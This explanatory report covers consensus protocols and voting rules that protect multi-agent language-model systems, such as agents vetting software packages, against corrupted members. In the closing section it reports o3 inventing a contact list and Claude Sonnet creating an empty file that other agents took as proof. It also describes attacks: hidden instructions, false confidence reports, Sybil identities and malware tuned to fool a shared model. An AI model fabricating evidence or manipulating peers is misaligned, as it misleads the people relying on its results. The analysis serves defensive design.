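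That higher limit depends on knowing the longest time an honest message can take. Otherwise, agents can't tell a silent traitor from a slow honest agent. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied an intermediate case called partial synchrony, in which delays have a maximum but the protocol doesn't know it, or the maximum holds only after some unknown time. They showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that this case again requires 3*f* + 1 agents, even with signatures.

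| What the protocol knows about delays | Faults ten agents can tolerate, unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| The longest possible delay | 3 | 4 |
| A limit exists, but not what it is or when it starts | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 3, with random choices | 3, with random choices |

The last row needs random choices because, as Decentralized Thoughts (2021) notes, a protocol with no limit on delays must have some possible runs that never finish. With random choices, it can still finish quickly on average.

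Language-model agents may take seconds or hours to examine a package, so a company that wants the higher limit has to set a deadline and treat late agents as faulty. An attacker could exploit the deadline by slowing honest agents down. Castro and Liskov warn that delaying an honest computer is generally easier than taking it over. Delays never cause their protocol to give contradictory results, but a long enough delay can stop it from finishing.

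### Agreement is not truth

Within these limits, a protocol guarantees that all honest agents adopt the same output and that the process finishes, but not that the output is true. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system fed by a faulty radar, where the protocol can make all the computers use the same reading but can't correct it.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also argues that a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That may be reasonable for a battle plan, but if agents are voting on whether to install a package that contains malicious code, installing it is a bad decision however closely the honest agents were divided. An agreement protocol can replace the aggregator, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses of the aggregation rule. With two corrupted agents,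 a majority vote still needs the same margin among honest agents as it did with a central aggregator.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues found an example in their own protocol, which attaches signatures to a verdict so that others can check it later. Ten agents, two of them corrupted, judged whether evidence supported a claim about the climate. Five honest agents answered "insufficient evidence" and three answered "supported". Both corrupted agents voted "supported", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's published tie-breaking order favoured "supported". The verdict received the five signatures it needed, three of them from honest agents, and the resulting certificate was valid.

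Xu and colleagues required the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote, which removed this failure in their tests and reduced the share of tasks that received a certificate by at most two percentage points. A one-vote lead still doesn't prove that the honest agents favoured the winner. With two possible answers and two corrupted agents, proving that takes at least the 7–3 result from the section on voting.

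### Why language models fit badly

Castro and Liskov require every honest participant to be *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Their protocol compares short fingerprints of messages, so a single different character counts as disagreement. Two honest language models that find the same malicious code will describe it in different words, and even one model may word its report differently each time, so a quorum of seven matching reports might never form.

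The agents can avoid this by agreeing on their inputs instead of on a finished report. Each sends its verdict through the protocol, which gives every honest agent the same list. Each honest agent then runs the same fixed program to count the votes or calculate a median, so their results match exactly. If the agents instead use a language model to summarise the list, they may produce ten different summaries from identical inputs.

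Xu and colleagues tried to certify that agents agreed on their reasons as well as their verdict, by comparing how similar their explanations were. They proved that, for the same firm guarantee of a valid verdict, this extra test can never approve a task that a vote count alone would reject. In their experiments, the two methods approved the same tasks. A company that needs only a verdict therefore loses little by leaving explanations out of the protocol.

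Shared mistakes are the other difficulty. Castro and Liskov assume that participants fail independently, and recommend giving them different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators. Even this may not be enough. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post that discusses their paper, points out that different developers tend to make similar mistakes.

For AI agents, it helps to run the protocol in ordinary software outside the model. An instruction hidden in the package might then make a model give the wrong verdict, but it couldn't make the software send different verdicts to different agents. The company then has to estimate both how many computers might break the protocol and how many models might be misled. At most three of the ten computers may break the protocol, while the number of misled models determines whether the verdict can be trusted. If the same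 hidden instruction misleads all ten models, the computers will agree to install the package even if they all follow the protocol.

### Models that try to agree by talking

In some experiments, language models have to reach agreement themselves, without the protocol. *Can AI Agents Agree?* gave each honest agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. No agent had a stake in which number won. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw everyone else's, and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if all honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

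Only 41.6% of 600 runs without corrupted agents succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious also reduced success. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs without that warning and 59.1% with it.

Success fell further in the runs with eight honest agents and up to four corrupted ones. The corrupted agents mostly blocked agreement instead of steering it, and the groups ran out of time. But they were instructed to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, so the experiment is poor evidence that steering a group is hard. The stopping rule also helped them, because when four corrupted agents refused to stop, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. The corrupted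 agents caused this damage even though they couldn't send different messages to different recipients, the defining tactic in the Byzantine generals problem.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether a simple filter could help. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, played a similar game, but to succeed they only had to all hold the same number at the end. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, some protocol could guarantee agreement with up to seven corrupted agents. The models often failed well below that limit. With six corrupted agents, they failed in all ten trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

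The filter removed the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, much as a truncated mean does. In one test, it always removed six from each end, whatever the true number of corrupted agents:

| Corrupted agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large. Overestimating the number of corrupted agents did no harm here, because the honest proposals that remained were close together. It might do harm when agents disagree about evidence.

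The classical proofs cover agents that update their numbers by a fixed formula. Anand and Pappas's agents instead used a language model to choose their next proposals, and the two did not find a new guarantee for such agents. The filter kept working even with more than seven corrupted agents, but only because those agents pushed towards the ends of the range and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a more sophisticated attacker could avoid removal by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

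### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that their method, CP-WBFT, gets good results when six out of seven agents are faulty. It gives more influence to confident agents. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, breaking ties by the number of supporters.

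In one version, each model states its confidence. In another, a small program estimates that confidence from the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained the program to detect when the model's answers are correct. When every agent could communicate with every other, the second version raised the average agent's accuracy from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. Stated confidence raised it from 70% to 90% on mathematics questions, but only from 25.7% to 30% on safety questions.

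These results don't contradict the one-third limit. The classical limit covers participants that may do anything, including lie about their confidence, whereas the "faulty" agents here were weaker models that followed the protocol and tried to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o mini. In the mathematics test that began at 70%, the six faulty agents must have been right at least 65% of the time before any communication. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model did much better on them. The experiment therefore tested whether confidence can identify the best model in a cooperative group.

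Six real attackers could all give the same wrong answer with 100% confidence. The honest agent could at best match their confidence, and would then lose because more agents supported the wrong answer. Even one attacker could win if no honest agent claimed 100% confidence, since every agent that heard the false answer would adopt it. Lee and colleagues criticize CP-WBFT for relying on agents to report their confidence honestly. Reading confidence from a model's internal activity is safer than asking the model, but only if the company trusts whoever runs the model, because an organization that controls a corrupted agent can send any confidence figure it likes.

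### Agents that score their neighbours

Lee and colleagues propose *Self-Anchored Consensus* (SAC), in which no agent relies on another's stated confidence. Each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score that answer from 0 to 1. In every later round, it does the following:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
2. It scores each answer it receives.
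3. Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own answer, or keeps it if none of the others is better.

*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable agent may have. If agents discard up to *F* answers, a sparse network could split into groups that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (*F* + 1)-*robust*, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. After discarding *F* answers, that agent still receives an answer from at least one neighbour outside its group.

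If all ten agents in the package example can communicate, they meet this condition for *F* up to four. But Lee and colleagues also count an honest agent with a wrong answer as unreliable. With two corrupted agents, *F* = 4 allows only two wrong answers from the eight honest agents, which give more than two about 45% of the time. The guarantee covers the scores of the answers an agent keeps and the flow of information through the network, but the agents may still finish with different answers. If they do, someone has to count the answers, or the agents have to send them through an agreement protocol.

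Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven. In most tests, there were four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one attacker that gave poor answers with 100% stated confidence. The HMMT test instead had four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three attackers. These are the results after six rounds when every agent could communicate with every other:

| Test | One strong agent before discussion | CP-WBFT, majority of the group | SAC, majority of the group |
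|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

SAC prevented the collapse that false confidence caused in CP-WBFT. But that attack targeted CP-WBFT's known weakness. To exploit SAC's weakness, an attacker would need to write a false answer that other models score highly. Attackers in the Duke tests often defeated DecentLLMs, which also relied on models to score answers. Lee and colleagues tested only attackers that sent stored answers from a weaker model. They also warn that an overconfident agent may discard its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong.

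Except on MATH-500, the SAC groups did about as well as one strong agent, or worse. On HMMT, the four honest agents held four of the seven votes, and all of them were right on every problem before the discussion began. A majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100% with seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for SAC. For a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether to install a package, the ten organizations could send blind votes through an agreement protocol and have every agent count the same list.

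## Choosing the aggregator at random and rotating it

Ten organizations that need only a verdict can all count the same votes, so none of them has to act as aggregator. If they want a written report, or want someone to weigh the agents' reasons, one agent has to do it, and that agent can write anything. Choosing the agent at random each time prevents one agent from controlling every output.

### Three ways to take turns

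In a *fixed rota*, the ten agents take turns as aggregator in a known order. In a *fresh draw*, the company picks one of the ten at random for each package, so the same agent may serve twice in a row. In a *random panel*, the company draws several agents for each package. Each reads all ten reports and gives a verdict, and the majority of the panel decides.

Suppose two of the ten agents are corrupted. A corrupted aggregator always imposes a false verdict, and an honest one never does. The table compares the designs over ten decisions:

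| Design | Average number of captures | Chance of at least one capture | Attacker knows who is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent aggregator, picked by lot | 2 | 20% | Yes |
| Fixed rota | 2 | 100% | Yes |
| Fresh draw | 2 | 89% | No |
| Random panel of three | 0.67 | 50% | No |
| Random panel of five | 0 | 0% | No |

If two of ten agents are corrupted, a random draw picks an honest aggregator 80% of the time, but ten draws in a row all pick honest ones only 11% of the time. A random panel of three has a corrupted majority 6.7% of the time, because 8 of the 120 possible panels include both corrupted agents. A panel of five can't have a corrupted majority, but five agents then have to read every report.

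Honest aggregators also make mistakes, and a corrupted panel member can exploit those mistakes. If each honest aggregator misjudges one package in ten, independently of the others, the output is wrong 28% of the time with one aggregator drawn at random, 17% with a panel of three and 9% with a panel of five.

Rotating a single aggregator spreads captures out without reducing their average number, which can be better or worse than keeping a permanent aggregator. If one malicious package can give an attacker the company's whole network, drawing a new aggregator for each decision raises the risk of at least one capture over ten decisions from 20% to 89%. If each capture does a little damage that the company can undo, rotation is safer because it avoids the 20% chance that every output is false. Honest agents will also handle most later decisions and can correct earlier ones. If the company draws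 a different agent to review each installation, the chance that both the aggregator and the reviewer are corrupted is 2.2%.

Rotation therefore suits decisions that are numerous, small and reversible, such as sorting bug reports or approving packages that run in a sandbox. Drawing a single aggregator is a poor way to approve an update for every computer the company owns, because a corrupted aggregator would make one decision in five.

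### Keeping the attacker guessing

The averages in the table assume that the attacker can't choose when to attack. With a fixed rota, it can wait until a corrupted agent is the aggregator, then submit a malicious package and succeed every time. Drawing a new aggregator at random for each submission lowers the success rate to 20% per attempt. But an attacker that can keep resubmitting the package will probably succeed eventually, so a failed attempt needs a penalty, such as a ban on the publisher.

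Unpredictability also helps against an attacker that hasn't yet corrupted anyone. If the attacker can bribe or hack only one agent, it knows which one to target when the aggregator is permanent or follows a rota. If the company draws a new aggregator at random for each decision, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) notes that supporters of choosing citizens by lot make a similar argument about bribery. The advantage disappears if the company announces the chosen agent long before the decision, so it should draw the aggregator after the reports are in and allow little time for the job.

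### Random dictatorship

The company could also pick one agent at random and adopt its answer, ignoring the other nine. This rule, called *random dictatorship*, is strategyproof because an agent's answer matters only if the company picks that agent, and the agent then gets whatever it named.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn voters' rankings into a probability for each option. He proved that any strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules of two types, those in which only one voter can affect the outcome and those in which only two fixed options can win.

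An example of the second type is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This can pick an option even when every voter prefers another. If all ten agents prefer the sandbox to blocking, and blocking to installing, the draw may still offer only blocking and installing, so blocking wins. Random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never picks an option when every voter prefers some other option. This result requires at least three options and voters who are never indifferent between two of them.

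In the sandbox example from the section on voting, "install" won with four of the ten votes. Under random dictatorship, it would win 40% of the time, and "sandbox" and "block" would each win 30% of the time. An agent that prefers "block" would no longer gain by voting for "sandbox". The two corrupted agents add 20 percentage points to the chance that "install" wins, however the honest agents vote, whereas under majority or plurality voting they can decide the result when the honest vote is close.

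Random dictatorship is harder to apply when agents are indifferent between some options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) discusses a natural extension in which agents take turns, in random order, narrowing the options to their favourites among those that remain. The resulting lottery may be worse for every agent than some other lottery.

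Random dictatorship also misses compromises. If five agents put "install" first, five put "block" first, and all ten consider "sandbox" nearly as good as their favourite, the draw never picks "sandbox". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that random dictatorship can fall arbitrarily far short of the best compromise in a model of how an AI system affects people with different preferences.

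### When one random agent is the best guide

*A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues) gives a reason to use random dictatorship even when every agent is honest and wants the right answer. In the paper's model, the company knows how accurate the agents are but not how their errors are related, so it judges each rule by how well the rule performs when the errors are related in the worst possible way.

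Suppose all ten agents are honest and each is right 70% of the time. A randomly chosen agent is then right 70% of the time, however the errors are related. A majority vote can do worse, as in this case:

| Package | "Unsafe" votes | How often | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 50% | Right |
| Malicious | 4 | 50% | Wrong |
| Safe | 0 | 50% | Right |
| Safe | 6 | 50% | Wrong |

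On average, seven of the ten agents are right, but the majority is right only half the time. The gap can be much larger. Suppose 100 agents are all right about the same 4% of packages, and only 49 of them are right about each of the rest. Each agent can still be right 51% of the time, although the majority is wrong about 96% of packages.

Random dictatorship uses the answer of one randomly chosen agent and ignores the other nine. Its chance of being right on any package equals the share of agents that are right about it. Correlation between the agents' errors can change how that share varies from package to package, but not its average. A majority rule adopts any answer that gets six votes out of ten, so it can fail badly if narrow majorities tend to be wrong.

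No rule can guarantee more than 70%, because all ten agents might always make the same mistakes, and then together they would be no more accurate than one agent. Arieli and colleagues also compare each rule with an ideal aggregator that knows how the errors are related. In the table, that aggregator would always be right, since each vote count occurs with only one kind of package. Random dictatorship can fall 30 points short of the ideal, and every other rule can fall further short. With ten agents, the theorem holds if each is right at most 90% of the time on both safe and malicious packages. If the agents are more accurate, or if there are only two, another rule may have a smaller worst-case shortfall.

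When errors are independent, this protection greatly reduces accuracy. Ten honest agents are right 90% of the time by majority vote and 70% by random dictatorship. With 100 agents, the majority is almost always right, while random dictatorship stays at 70%. The loss may be smaller for agents that share a model. In tests by Bilgin and colleagues, a majority of five such agents was barely more accurate than one, if at all. Arieli and colleagues leave open which mild limits on the possible relationships among agents' answers would make majority voting the better choice.

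The worst case comes from honest agents whose errors are related in an unlucky way, not from agents that lie. With two corrupted agents out of ten, random dictatorship is right 56% of the time. Guo and Kong's rule, which discards extreme votes and then follows a random remaining one, guarantees 60%.

### Capturing the draw

Whoever controls the draw can choose the aggregator. Walsh points out that people who lose by lottery may have to take the chair's word that it was fair, and that it is hard to show that a single draw was fair. Even repeated draws provide little evidence of rigging. Suppose a fair lottery would pick one of the two corrupted agents in two of ten draws on average, and a rigged lottery picks one in four of ten. A fair lottery would still pick one at least four times in about 12% of sets of ten draws.

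Walsh suggests that the participants produce the random number together instead. The company numbers the agents from 0 to 9, and each agent submits a whole number in the same range. The last digit of the total identifies the aggregator. If even one agent chooses its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have chosen, all ten results are equally likely.

An agent that sees the other nine numbers first can make itself the aggregator. If they add up to 47, agent 3 can submit 6 to bring the total to 53. The commitments described in the section on Delphi prevent this by fixing every number before any agent reveals one.

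An agent can still refuse to reveal its number, and how much this helps corrupted agents depends on the company's response. If the company counts a missing number as zero, the two corrupted agents can wait for the eight honest numbers and then reveal both of their own, either one, or neither. This gives them four possible totals. By committing to suitable numbers beforehand, they can raise their chance of getting the job from 20% to 80%. If the company instead expels any agent that refuses and repeats the draw among the rest, their chance is 29%.

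With a *verifiable random function*, agents don't need to reveal numbers to each other. Each agent has a secret key and a matching public key. It uses the secret key and a public starting value, called a seed, to calculate a number that looks random, along with a proof that anyone can check using the public key. The agent with the lowest number becomes the aggregator. An attacker can't calculate an honest agent's number in advance without that agent's secret key, and each key allows only one valid number per seed.

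The seed must be outside the agents' control. If the company derives it from the ten reports, the last agent to submit can keep rewording its report until its number is very low. After a thousand versions, it would usually be almost certain to win. The agents also have to register their keys before the seed is public, or a corrupted agent could try many keys in the same way.

Choosing the aggregator at random doesn't protect the group if the list it is drawn from is unfair. If the company gives agents with good records more chances, two corrupted agents that have earned half the total weight will win half the draws. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes related problems in systems where organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. One such system bases reputation partly on how much data and training each participant reports, which others can't easily verify.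 Dishonest validators can also vote against rivals' good work to push them off the committee. If this removed four honest agents from the pool of ten, the chance of a corrupted majority on a panel of three would rise from 6.7% to 20%. Abed and colleagues require validators to publish the values behind each vote so that others can recalculate it.

Quotas also let attackers improve their chance of selection by lying about their traits. If every panel must include an agent from each of three model providers, a corrupted agent that falsely claims to be the only one from its provider gets a seat every time. Citizens' assemblies have a similar problem, because volunteers report their own traits and organizers must fill quotas for age, education and so on. De Azevedo and Gölz cite proofs that, under two existing selection methods, liars can raise their chance of selection almost to certainty as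 the pool grows.

Their own method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one qualifies, but their algorithm avoids the enormous number of draws that real quotas would require. They call this *maximum-entropy* selection because it makes the result as unpredictable as the quotas allow. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, it limits the gains from lying as well as any method can. The method can't help if only one candidate claims a required trait, so the company should check which model each agent runs on. With only ten agents, the company can also publish a numbered list of every valid panel and draw the number in public.

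### Rotating leaders in practice

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the agents replace a leader only when it appears to have failed. Some newer systems change leaders routinely. Jo and Park describe Trusted MultiLLMN, a system for language models with a different leader in each round. The leader proposes an answer, and the other agents vote for it if they consider it better than their own. Votes carry weights based on reputation, and the proposal passes if it gets more than two-thirds of the total weight. Otherwise, the next leader proposes an answer.

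A corrupted leader can't impose an answer without enough votes, so the vote provides most of the protection against capture. But each bad leader can waste a round, and rounds are slow with language models. Lee and colleagues also criticize the system because several bad leaders in a row force resource-intensive re-elections. In Jo and Park's simulations, the delay in two leader-based designs grew almost in proportion to the number of corrupted agents, while their leaderless system, DecentLLMs, took about 221 seconds regardless of that number.

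Those simulations assumed that all the corrupted leaders came first. If the order is random and two of ten agents are corrupted, those two take the first two turns only 2.2% of the time, and the group reaches an honest leader after 1.2 rounds on average. An attacker that can arrange the order can cause the two-round delay every time.

The other weakness is that a mediocre answer can win. Suppose ten honest agents can rank all their answers correctly, and a proposal needs six votes, including the leader's own. The fifth-best answer passes, because the leader and the five agents with worse answers all support it. Any of the top five answers would pass, so a group with leaders chosen in random order settles on the best one only 20% of the time. Requiring seven votes raises this to 25%. The agents would get a better answer by comparing all ten at once, if they can judge them reliably.

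### The election of the doge

Venice combined lots and votes to elect its doge from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The process started with the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles:

| Drawn by lot | Whom they elected |
|---|---|
| 30 council members, then 9 of those 30 | 40 people |
| 12 of the 40 | 25 people |
| 9 of the 25 | 45 people |
| 11 of the 45 | 41 people |
| None: all 41 served | The doge |

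The lots made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the votes required large majorities. Each of the 40 people chosen in the first election needed support from seven of the nine electors, and the doge needed 25 of the final 41 votes. This made it much harder for a faction to impose a choice than to block one. A faction with a fifth of the council would have won at least seven of the first nine places in only about 0.03% of draws, but it would have won at least three, enough to block any candidate, in about 26%.

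The company could use the same combination by drawing a panel of five and requiring four "safe" verdicts before it installs a package. To get an unsafe package installed, the two corrupted agents would need at least two honest members to make a mistake. They could block a safe package whenever both were on the panel, which would happen 22% of the time, so the company would need someone to review blocked packages.

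### Has anyone tested it?

A limited search found no experiment that tested whether choosing a language-model aggregator at random, or rotating it, prevents capture. Jo and Park measured delay and answer quality instead. None of the six rules that Wang and colleagues attacked uses random choice or rotation, and the defence that Wolf and colleagues based on Venice kept the same summarizer throughout.

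The case for rotation rests on calculations that assume honest aggregators resist false reports. But one deceptive report could mislead the honest summarizers that Wolf and colleagues tested, so corrupted agents may not need to be chosen as summarizer to influence the answer. A useful experiment would let two corrupted agents write reports and also serve as summarizer if chosen, then compare a permanent summarizer, one drawn at random each time, and a randomly chosen panel.

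## Capture through membership, shared models and the agenda

A lottery among ten agents protects the company only if they are ten separate agents. Majority votes, truncated means and quorums have the same weakness, because each works only while the number of corrupted agents, *f*, stays within a limit. An attacker can push *f* past that limit without changing the rule, by adding agents. It can also exploit a flaw that the honest agents share, or influence which question they answer.

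### One party under many names

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur described the *Sybil attack*, in which one party joins a system under many identities. The attack is easy with software agents, since anyone with one working agent can run copies of it under new names.

Suppose the company lets any registered agent review packages, and the attacker adds identities to its original two. If it adds two, four of the 12 participants are corrupted, one more than an agreement protocol for 12 can be guaranteed to withstand. If it adds seven instead, nine of the 17 are corrupted, and they win a majority vote even if all eight honest agents oppose them. Under random dictatorship, the nine would win 53% of the draws.

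False identities can also create a false reputation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, gives the example of three identities that report good experiences with a fourth. An agent that checks the fourth one's record sees what looks like independent praise. The report also describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. People may have innocent reasons to run many agents, so the gap doesn't prove an attack, but it shows that the number of agents can be a very poor guide to the number of people behind them.

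### Voting rules that ignore extra names

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Vincent Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008) identifies all the rules that have this property, treat every option alike, and never make a voter worse off for voting. With two options, the most decisive of these rules adopts an option if every vote supports it and otherwise tosses a fair coin, so a second vote for the same option changes nothing. With more options, the rule draws two at random and applies the same test to them.

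This protection makes the vote almost useless. Ten honest agents that are each independently right 70% of the time are all right only 2.8% of the time. Because the rule tosses a coin when they disagree, it is right 51.4% of the time. One corrupted agent can also force a coin toss by dissenting whenever the others agree.

False-name-proof voting rules can work better if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer showed in 2008 that, with such a cost, a rule for two options can pick the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. But if voters can form groups and share the cost of extra votes, the best rule that resists them picks the majority's choice much less reliably. The cost must also outweigh what a voter could gain, and an attacker that could take over a company's network has far more to gain than an honest reviewer.

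### Keeping false names out

Douceur argued that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks. The simplest remedy is admission control, where the company chooses the ten agents itself or accepts only those from organizations it has contracts with. This suits an internal panel, but whoever keeps the list can fill it with allies, and it excludes outsiders who know something about the package.

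The company could instead charge for each identity. If each one costs $1,000, the attacker pays $7,000 for seven extra identities, while the eight honest agents pay $8,000 between them. A fee high enough to deter a rich attacker would probably drive honest reviewers away first.

Another approach is to tie each agent to a person or organization that answers for it. Reid and colleagues suggest issuing each person at most one root credential, from which all of that person's agents get their identities. The company could then count one vote per owner, however many agents the owner runs. The necessary checks usually rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and Reid and colleagues note that such checks are hard to do at scale. The checks also reduce privacy, and an attacker can pay people to lend their credentials. According to the report, there is no widely trusted issuer of agent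 credentials yet, and without a central provider it is hard to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.

### How many votes ten agents are worth

Ten agents with ten different owners may still make the same mistakes. The jury theorem assumes that their errors are independent. When they are not, the *effective number of votes* estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth:

effective number of votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

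Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if the agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging *n* independent votes divides their variance, a measure of random spread, by *n*. Correlation multiplies the variance of that average by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the panel's average varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes.

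| Correlation | Ten agents | 100 agents | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 votes, and no number of further agents can bring the total above two.

The formula measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right. It values the ten honest agents with related errors, from the section on random dictatorship, at 2.3 votes, yet their majority was right less often than a single agent.

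### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Shared training doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

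Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether the models shared a maker or design. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for a panel to catch.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about once in 5,000 cases if they had been independent.

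People often disagree about such statements, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. But on another test, where each question had a definite correct answer, the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the main result only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking them to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. The judges never saw each other's answers, so none of this came from the conformity that Shu measured in debates.

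Anthropic gives examples of agents making the same choice when many others were available. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game together, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity all flooded the system with job requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

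These are anecdotes, and most involve choices with no correct answer. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. That expectation is less reassuring for a package review, where all ten agents receive the same files and question.

### How far mixing models helps

If copies of one model share its mistakes, the obvious remedy is to use models from different makers. Kohli's results suggest that this helps only slightly, while *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found a larger benefit. The last two columns apply the formula to ten agents:

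| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Ten agents, one family | Ten agents, ten families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0 votes | 2.2 votes |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 votes | 2.5 votes |

Ten copies of one model with one prompt would probably be worth even less than ten different models from the same family. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed groups usually beat identical agents that used the same amount of computation. But *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reviews earlier work with conflicting results, including evidence that too much variety can reduce performance on reasoning tasks. Adding a weak model may make a panel's answers less correlated but less accurate.

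Which company made a model is a poor guide to which models to combine. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between the scores of Claude and GPT models ranged from −0.45 on one task to 0.38 on another. Choosing models whose texts differ doesn't necessarily help either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that differences in the meaning of models' texts did not predict whether the models would fail together.

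The company can instead test candidate models on packages whose status it already knows and choose those that fail on different packages. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives some support for this. When a program learned how to combine 15 models' probability estimates, it tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were more independent. The weights were almost unrelated to the models' individual accuracy.

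Kohli's panel was no better than its best member, so a company that cared only about accuracy could use that model alone. It would then depend entirely on that model and its maker, which is a reason to keep a mixed panel even when it adds little accuracy.

### One flaw, one source or one supplier

These correlations come from ordinary questions, but an attacker can design a package to fool the agents. If the company's agents all run on one publicly available model, the attacker can test disguised versions of its malware on that model until one passes. All eight honest agents may then answer "safe" along with the two corrupted ones. That vote of ten to nil would meet any margin the company might require, and the company would install the malware, although this isn't capture in the strict sense.

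*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse". In its hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents are built from one base model. Criminals find a phrasing that the model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

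Mixing models protects much less against a poisoned source. If all ten agents consult the same security database and someone has altered its entry for the package, ten different models can read the entry correctly and reach the same false conclusion. The 2026 report describes a case in AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

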